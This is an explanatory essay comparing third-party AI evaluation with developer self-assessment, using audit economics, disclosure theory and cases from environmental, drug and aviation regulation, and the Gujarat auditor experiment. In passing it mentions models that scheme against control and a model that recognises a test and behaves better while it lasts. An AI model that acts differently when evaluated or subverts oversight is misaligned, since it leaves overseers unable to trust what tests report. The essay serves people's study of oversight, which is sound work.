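# What third-party AI evaluation is worth compared with developer self-assessment

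## Who assesses AI models, and what makes an assessment informative

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation that neither develops an AI model nor belongs to its developer assesses the model or the company behind it. Self-assessment is an older practice, in which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tests its own models and publishes the findings. Most readers of either kind of report, from governments to insurers to ordinary users, cannot repeat the work, so they have to decide how far to believe it.

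Developers assess four broad areas. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or carry out AI research with little human help. They assess behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. They also test safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse certain requests and the monitors that watch its output. Some developers also describe company practice, including how well they protect the model from theft, how their staff use it, and who decides on its release.

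The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes a two-stage routine. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This routine does not easily cover company practices such as governance and safety culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments also covered these comparatively little, concentrating on capabilities and, increasingly, behaviour. An exception is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which outside reviewers grade whole companies.

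Developers publish most of their findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues, with evidence, about the level of catastrophic risk from its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) puts the August 2026 edition at 186 pages, almost all of it new material. Developers don't follow a common format. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* (2026) notes that OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.6 models lacks many things an Anthropic card contains. So when a card doesn't mention a danger, a reader cannot tell whether the developer looked and found nothing, never looked, or left out the result.

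### The assessors

Developers' own staff do much of the assessment of AI models. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, judged that internal evaluation was more mature and robust at the time than independent evaluation, but was unlikely to be sufficient without it.

An assessor from outside the company may still have a stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. A rival has the expertise and little reason to flatter, but it gains commercially from bad results, and it may also hesitate to criticize a company that will assess its models in turn. A business partner has an interest in good results. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, would evaluate its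 models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture and a rival laboratory both meet the formal definition of a third party, so a reader learns little from the label alone. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

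Government testers do not depend on the developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge that a company lacks. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found safety issues before release that developers then fixed. But participation was voluntary, and evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access.

The outside evaluators that matter most here are these:

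- METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research, which looks for scheming. It describes its goal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, including the help a model could give to someone making a pathogen.
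- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, such as deception and manipulation, and builds open tools for doing so.
- Irregular, a commercial security company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, some of them before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, which sits within the Commerce Department.

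Until recently, these groups mostly worked from outside the AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's, and OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

### Testing, reviewing and verifying

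"METR evaluated the model" can describe three quite different jobs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and may have run new tests. It had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. METR then ran the model on its own suite of software tasks. Such work produces new facts, but they need interpreting, and METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on its choices of method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Radar #28*, from the newsletter Against Moloch, points out that evaluators in biology have to combine cheap but less definitive tests with expensive laboratory experiments.

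Or METR may have reviewed an argument, taking the developer's evidence largely as given and asking whether the conclusion follows. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. The same organisation reviewed the same developer's report both times, but the second review surely had a better chance of finding a hidden mistake.

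The remaining job is to verify a factual claim, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for the computing power used in training. The claim may also concern a very small detail. For example, in May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising a survey on the use of its model.

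That review is a good reason to keep the three jobs apart. METR found the factual slip, and it also found the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate to establish that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the first two findings.

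Each job also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests, and that documents describe how a safeguard's designers intended it to work, not how it does work. New tests can show what a model does without showing whether anyone at the company acts on the result.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different, and finds it odd that well-known papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two. He also suspects that when risks become serious, third parties will generate only a small subset of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. If he is right, a reviewer's conclusions can be no better than the measurements the company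 chose to make and share, except where someone verifies them.

Assessments also differ in who decides what they examine. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. An assessment that starts from such claims can miss dangers about which the developer has claimed nothing. An outsider can instead start from a danger, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when it set out to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

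### Finding a problem and reporting it

Accounting research has a short definition of what a reader wants from any assessor. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, names this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, is greater assurance that financial reporting is of high quality, which is broader but does not separate the auditor's ability to find problems from the auditor's willingness to report them.

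Carried over to AI, the definition has two parts. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an assessor finds a serious problem that exists. The reporting probability, *r*, is the chance that the assessor discloses the problem once it has found it. The chance that a real problem reaches the reader is then

*d* × *r*.

How informative an assessment is depends on the product of the assessor's ability to find serious problems and willingness to disclose them, so an assessor with none of either scores zero. Either failure produces a report with no serious problems in it. A reader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the model is safe, the test was weak, or the assessor withheld what it found.

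DeAngelo's phrase about the market matters because readers do not watch the audit and must judge it by what they can observe about the auditor. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, tied an auditor's credibility to the statistical power of its tests (the chance that a test detects an error that exists). They argued that the auditor's name leads readers to revise their prior beliefs about whether the accounts contain a material error. By the same reasoning, METR's name on a report should change a reader's beliefs only to the extent that METR was likely to find and disclose problems in that particular evaluation, with the access it had.

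The definition does not account for false alarms. Both probabilities concern problems that exist, so an assessor who condemned every model would score perfectly. To judge a damning report, readers also need to know how often the assessor raises false alarms.

A developer's own staff are usually better than outsiders at finding problems. They know how they trained the model, they can test it at any stage, and they can ask the colleague who built the part that looks wrong. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, miss problems that arise earlier in development or during use inside the company. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo hopes to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion,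 but NTIA also says that self-assessment has better access to relevant material.

People expect outsiders to be better at reporting, because a developer that announces a serious problem with its own model may have to delay the release and lose customers. NTIA observed that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than external evaluators. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had volunteered alarming information that it had no duty to disclose, but even he counted the August report moderately in its favour only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

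Outsiders can be better than developers at finding problems when the subject is specialised, as with pathogens, or when a close-knit team has stopped doubting itself. But they can also have reasons to keep quiet. Barnes, who founded METR, has written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", because developers give it free access to their models, in several cases for research unconnected with any particular evaluation.

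The two probabilities also interact, so a policy that raises one can lower the other. Access raises *d*, but the developer grants the access and can attach conditions that lower *r*. A software trade association described a similar effect inside companies when it told NTIA that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make firms examine themselves less thoroughly. The argument is self-interested but plausible.

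### Why look at other industries

Nobody knows *d* or *r* for AI evaluators with any precision, because the field is young and later events seldom show whether an assessment was right. If an assessor calls the catastrophic risk from a model low and no catastrophe follows, the assessor may have been right, or the risk may have been one in fifty and the world lucky. Other industries have better records of outcomes. Bond defaults are observable, and Rajgopal and colleagues could study failed audits through the US securities regulator's enforcement releases and lawsuits against auditors.

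Evidence about *r* carries over best. Being paid by the client, or fearing to lose the client, probably affects an assessor's candour about as much at an AI company as at a factory. Evidence about *d* carries over badly, because detection depends on technique. Skill at reading ledgers has no bearing on whether a test can catch a deceptive model, and a model may recognise the test and behave better while it lasts. Factory owners have always been able to do the same during an inspection, but a model can do it without its developer's involvement.

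The comparison has weak points even for *r*. AI evaluators have no settled measures like the written rules that accountants check books against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no established method exists for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Without such rules, an assessor under pressure can soften a finding without writing anything false. Commercial pressure may therefore do more damage in AI than in accounting.

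AI products also change quickly. Annual accounts describe a year that is over, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Even an honest assessor's clean report on last month's model is therefore weaker evidence about this month's model.

Finally, AI evaluators have few potential clients. A large accounting firm can lose one client and still have many others. An evaluator of the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen companies to study, and if it falls out with one, it loses a good part of its subject matter, even if it never took a fee. Reporting rates from industries with many clients may therefore overstate those of AI evaluators. The size of the difference depends on the evaluator. Shlegeris says that Redwood relies little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be unwelcome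 but would not threaten its existence.

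## What a developer's own safety report can tell an outsider

A developer has an advantage over outsiders in finding a model's problems because it knows how it trained the model, controls the computers it runs on, and can have staff work with it for weeks before anyone else sees it.

Daily use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company made limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. An outside evaluator with a fixed set of tests would probably have missed these failures too, since OpenAI's own fixed tests did.

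Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, the labour behind content moderation, and costs and infrastructure. To estimate a model's carbon emissions, for example, an outsider has to know how much computing power the developer used and where the data centre is, and most outsiders don't. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so they depend on what the developer chose to release.

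If developers reported everything they found, outsiders would add little on many questions. The doubt is mostly about whether they do. According to a well-known argument in economics, self-interest alone should lead them to.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate 1981 papers. A seller knows the quality of its goods, and the buyers do not. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any claim it makes.

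Take five AI developers whose models fail seriously in 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 of every thousand tasks. Customers know that these are the five rates, but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they believe fails less. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 20, for each of them. The two best developers then look worse than they are, so they publish. That changes what customers make of the others:

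| Failure rates of the silent developers | Rate customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 0 and 10 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 30, 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | nobody |

Customers judge a developer that discloses nothing by the average safety of all such developers, so any developer safer than that average has a reason to disclose. Each disclosure lowers the average for those still silent, which gives the next safest a reason to disclose, until only the least safe developer is silent and customers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It requires only that customers can check developers' claims and are suspicious of silence, so it can happen without honest developers or a disclosure law.

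If the argument held for AI, a system card would be close to complete. It doesn't hold, and the same example shows why.

Suppose that publishing harms a developer as much as 12 extra failures per thousand would, perhaps by revealing a trade secret, prompting a lawsuit, or describing a weakness that attackers can use. The developers with 0 and 10 failures per thousand still publish. The developer with 20 does not, because customers assume that silent developers have 30, so the benefit of publishing would be worth only 10 fewer failures, less than the harm of 12. Customers can then no longer tell a middling model from the worst one.

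Or suppose that publishing is free, but each developer has only an even chance of having run the test. Developers with rates of 0, 10 and 20 publish their results if they have them. Customers then assume a rate of about 24 for every silent developer. This benefits the developers at 30 and 40, because customers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran the test. Readers of system cards have much the same problem. The cards follow no common format, so a missing result could mean that the developer didn't run the test or that it withheld the result.

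The assumption that nobody can lie is also shaky, because few readers can rerun a developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Someone could at least check a failure rate one day, but a statement that the developer "found no evidence" of deception may be true only because the search was poor.

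Finally, customers have to penalize companies for not reporting, and there is little sign that they do. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting of environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. If customers had interpreted silence as the theory says they should, reporting nothing would have made the companies look worse.

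Leaving a result out of a safety report is informative when a reader has good reason to think the developer has that result, for instance because it published the same measurement last time. A test that disappears from a company's reports therefore deserves more suspicion than one that never appeared in them. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models, but its most recent release in the study mentioned such evaluations only vaguely.

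### Companies that turn themselves in

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has, under its Audit Policy, reduced or waived fines for companies that discover violations through their own checks, report them within 21 days and correct them, in most cases within 60 days. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities did so between 1997 and 2003.

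*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a later version of their study, tests whether self-reporting is a sign of a well-run plant. In a sample of 19,986 facilities, they matched 688 that had reported themselves with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After reporting themselves, these facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group would predict. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, against an earlier average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often.

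But the gain came from facilities that already had clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. So a self-report was a good sign to regulators mainly when the company already had a good history. The published *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that companies that disclosed violations did improve, and that the lighter enforcement they received seems to have been warranted.

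The 2008 result has a weakness that bears directly on self-assessment. Its figures for accidental releases come from a register to which the facilities themselves report, so a plant that merely got worse at noticing spills would also appear to improve. The facilities also chose whether to join, and matching on past records cannot remove every difference between those that joined and those that did not.

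*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed with those that regulators found. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and over 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. The disclosure policy's terms partly explain this. It excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and it does not waive the part of a fine that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules. AI developers may face similar incentives, and a safety report that discloses many minor problems may still omit a major one.

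Companies also disclose more of their own problems when they expect to be caught. Reviewing earlier studies, Toffel and Short report that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. A developer is therefore probably more likely to report a problem when outsiders have a real chance of finding it, so third-party evaluation can make self-assessment more honest even when the third party finds nothing.

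### Sponsored trials and the 737 MAX

Drug companies also test their own products. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturer-sponsored ones would.

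That is a moderate bias, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore sponsored trials because of it. The reviewers rated the evidence for it as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on the reporting of harms, which is the closest topic to an AI safety report, and the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether sponsorship made any difference.

The review's most useful finding for readers of system cards is that the usual quality checks did not reveal the bias, so it must enter somewhere else. Sponsored studies did no worse on random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the reviewers say a sponsor can influence a study,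 starting with how the question is framed. An AI developer can likewise choose the wrong question and still run a sound test of it.

Some of the gap could be innocent, since companies may choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. But that can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). A reader should trust a sponsored trial's tables more than its summary, and the same is probably true of a system card.

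The Boeing 737 MAX is a much worse case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether Boeing's designs meet its requirements. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor was giving it wrong readings.

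Boeing had evidence of the danger but did not give it to the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to give the FAA this result. In 2016 an authorized representative also raised concerns inside Boeing, including repeated activation and bad sensor data, which were both central to the crashes, but he did not relay his concerns to the FAA.

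Boeing's staff detected the problem, but the reporting failed. Detection was also imperfect. Boeing later acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests after a 2016 redesign gave the MCAS software more power over the aircraft. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it tests an early version of a model and releases a later one.

Boeing surveyed the staff of its delegated programme in November 2016, at the height of certification, and more than 520 people took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of those had experienced it more than once. They may not have given in to it, so we can't tell from the survey how many bad approvals resulted. The survey was an internal document, which the committee obtained from a whistleblower. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, he said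 that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure.

The committee investigated this aircraft because it had crashed, so the case can't be used to estimate how often delegated certification fails. It does show that formal compliance can be poor evidence of safety. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations, and the committee's staff thought this showed that the regulations were badly flawed. An AI developer's report that it followed its own safety policy may likewise be true but give outsiders little help in judging whether its system is safe.

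### How much AI developers report

Reuel and colleagues provide the largest comparison of what AI developers and outsiders publish, though it covers social impacts rather than catastrophic risk. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them produced entirely by third parties. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the result.

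Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations 2.64. Google's release reports averaged 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, so even Google's were typically closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result.

The gap is real, but the two averages exaggerate it. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these seven subjects, and a paper found by searching for bias evaluations is very unlikely to score 0 on bias. They scored every developer's report on all seven, even if the developer hadn't set out to cover them. The scores also measure only how much detail a source gave, so an unsound evaluation described in detail can outscore months of careful work summarized in one vague sentence of a system card.

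The differences between subjects are more informative than the averages. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and one interviewee explained that companies worry about toxic output because it harms their reputation. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Outsiders hardly covered the subject either, because they need the developer's records to do so. If a developer leaves such a subject out of its report, readers are unlikely to find the information elsewhere.

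Developers seem unable to report on some of these subjects and unwilling to report on others. The researchers attribute the gaps on privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods. But developers used to report environmental costs and then mostly stopped. One interviewee said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is one insider's account from a study based on ten interviews, but it is consistent with the figures.

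### Admissions against interest

An admission in a developer's safety report deserves more belief than a reassurance from the same company. A system card might describe a model as honest with its users because it is, because the developer tested it badly, or because the developer has something to hide. A card that describes the model as deceptive is harder to explain unless the claim is true, because a developer with an honest model has almost nothing to gain by writing it. For a similar reason, American courts, which normally exclude second-hand statements, accept them in some circumstances if they were seriously damaging to the person who made them.

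In its July 2026 account of its long-running model, OpenAI admitted that such models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that its own tests had missed the failures that later appeared in use.

OpenAI has little apparent reason to invent these failures. Admitting them casts doubt on its pre-deployment tests, the kind of tests developers use to reassure the public about a model. An outsider would also have struggled to discover the failures, since they appeared during limited use inside the company. A reader can therefore be nearly certain that they happened. It is much less clear how often such a model would fail in wider use, because limited use inside one company is a poor guide.

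A company can still benefit from admitting failures. OpenAI described the failures together with the repairs, and concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from their use. The failures are believable because they embarrass the company, but admitting them does not make its reassurance that the repairs worked any more credible.

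An admission also suggests that a company is willing to publish bad news, which matters when judging the rest of its report. The evidence from the EPA's programme suggests giving this sign of candour more weight when the company's record is good. Regulators disagreed about how to react to disclosures. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to regard a disclosure as a red flag, while an official who ran the programme said the EPA had to avoid seeming to pick on participants. AI developers will notice how readers respond to their admissions. If customers and governments conclude from OpenAI's admission that its models are worse than a silent rival's, they reward the rival for publishing nothing.

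### Features that make a self-report more credible

Checkable details help most when outsiders can use the model themselves. If a developer names the exact version it tested, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, a rival or an academic can repeat the test and contradict a false result. Publishing a false figure is therefore risky even before anyone has checked it. Naming the version would also show whether the developer changed the model after testing it, as Boeing did with MCAS.

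Toffel and Short argue that codes of conduct and most voluntary environmental programmes reveal little about a company, since a bad company can adopt them as easily as a good one. Reporting one's own violation is more informative because it invites a regulator's attention. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a release because of its own test result gives outsiders better evidence than one that says it takes safety seriously, since the delay puts the developer at a disadvantage and any developer can make the statement.

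Penalties for false statements would bring AI closer to the conditions the disclosure argument assumes, in which sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. These penalties would cover only claims definite enough to be false, and would not cover omissions. Boeing did not have to lie about the simulator test, because nobody had required it to disclose the result. Penalties therefore need to be combined with a duty to report, which the House committee's staff argued for on this ground.

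The last feature is a commitment, made before the results are known, to publish them whatever they are. If a developer announces in advance which tests it will run, readers can no longer put a missing result down to the test never having been run, and they can be fairly confident that the result was bad. But the developer still chooses the tests. Sponsored drug trials appeared no more prone than others to selective reporting of outcomes, yet their results still favoured the sponsor. An outsider should therefore have some say in what the developer commits to measure.

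## Who chooses and pays the inspector: the Gujarat experiment and private testing

Most outside assessors work for the party they assess. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, gives assessors a reason to go easy on their clients. The effect is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest assessor would have reported. Factory pollution is an exception because a second team can visit the factory and repeat the measurements.

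### Environmental audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is a fast-growing industrial state in India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. Its Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to a perceived failure of the board's own inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose auditors visit three times a year for about a day each time, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the plant and the board.

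The court and the board had considered conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor that filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

The system still worked badly. Before the experiment began, auditors, plants and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of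 polluting firms* (2013), a version of the study written for one of its funders, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

People usually worry that when the auditee pays, assessors will keep quiet about what they find, lowering the reporting probability, *r*. In Gujarat, this arrangement also lowered the detection probability, *d*, because a plant that only wants a pass has no reason to pay for laboratory work, and an auditor can't find a violation without taking samples.

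### What the researchers changed

The board let the researchers run a different system for half of the plants. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire private auditors of this kind. They left 240 plants under the old rules as a control group and randomly chose 233 for a treatment group, which had new rules for 2009 and 2010:

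- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
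- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control-group plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both sets of rules.

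### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence concerns suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. Of the colleges' readings, 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that were legal but high enough not to attract attention.

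The cluster alone would not have proved this, because a plant that wanted to spend as little as possible on filters would aim for just under the limit, and honest auditors would then report a similar cluster. The back-checks rule out that explanation because the true readings did not cluster just under the limit. The colleges also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor covering up for a client has no reason to hide good results, so these auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

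Across all the pollutants, the results were as follows:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings auditors reported as within the limit | Readings within the limit at back-check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant (control group) | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers (treatment group) | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

These are shares of readings, not of plants, and the colleges took about seven readings at each plant. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%.

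The figures also give a rough estimate of *d* × *r*, the chance that a real problem reaches the reader. In the control group, 44.3% of readings broke the limit, and auditors must have reported at least 28.8 of those 44.3 percentage points as legal, so at most about 35% of violations reached the board. In the treatment group, at most about 86% did. Both are upper bounds because they assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation. Emissions also change from day to day, so an honest auditor and a college would sometimes have got different readings.

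Some false reporting continued under the reform. For particulates, 39% of the treatment auditors' readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in each year, and the researchers found signs that the missing plants in the control group were especially dirty, which could distort the comparison between the groups. When they reweighted the data so that the plants that submitted audits resembled the whole sample, the fall in false reports was still large, at 19 percentage points instead of 23.

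### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the reform contributed. The treatment plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Anyone who cites Gujarat as evidence that central payment alone makes auditors honest is claiming more than the researchers did.

Some audit firms worked for treatment and control plants at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a treatment plant than at a control plant, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest or more competent firms. This result uses only the auditors' reports, so it could partly reflect differences in how much the two groups of plants actually polluted. Comparing each reading with its back-check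 deals with that problem, but the researchers had far less data for this comparison. The within-firm difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other reforms, so its timing provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus started, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to that trend and to the control group. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped even with the other reforms already in place. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so any other change that affected only treatment plants at the start of 2010 could have caused the same rise.

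There is also tentative evidence that back-checks worked on their own. Auditors whose clients had recently been back-checked became more accurate at control plants, where the old payment rules still applied, perhaps because they had begun to expect checks there too.

The parts probably needed one another. A simple way to see why is to compare what an auditor risks by telling the truth with what it risks by lying. Let *B* be the value of the business it would lose by reporting a violation, *p* the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* the loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money reports the violation when

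*p* × *L* > *B*.

Under the old rules, *B* was large and *p* was close to zero. Random assignment and central payment reduced *B* because the plant could no longer dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee. Back-checks raised *p*. The higher fee and the bonus raised *L* because an auditor with well-paid work has more to lose.

If *B* is 20,000 rupees and *p* is one in five, honest reporting is more profitable only if the auditor stands to lose more than 100,000 rupees. If *B* falls to 2,000, that threshold falls to 10,000, which is less than the 17,500-rupee difference between the highest and lowest rates in the bonus scheme. Checks are therefore much more effective once the client has lost its power over the auditor. A higher fee without checks would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have pocketed it or passed some of it back to the plant. If auditors had been randomly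 assigned but paid less than the work cost, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

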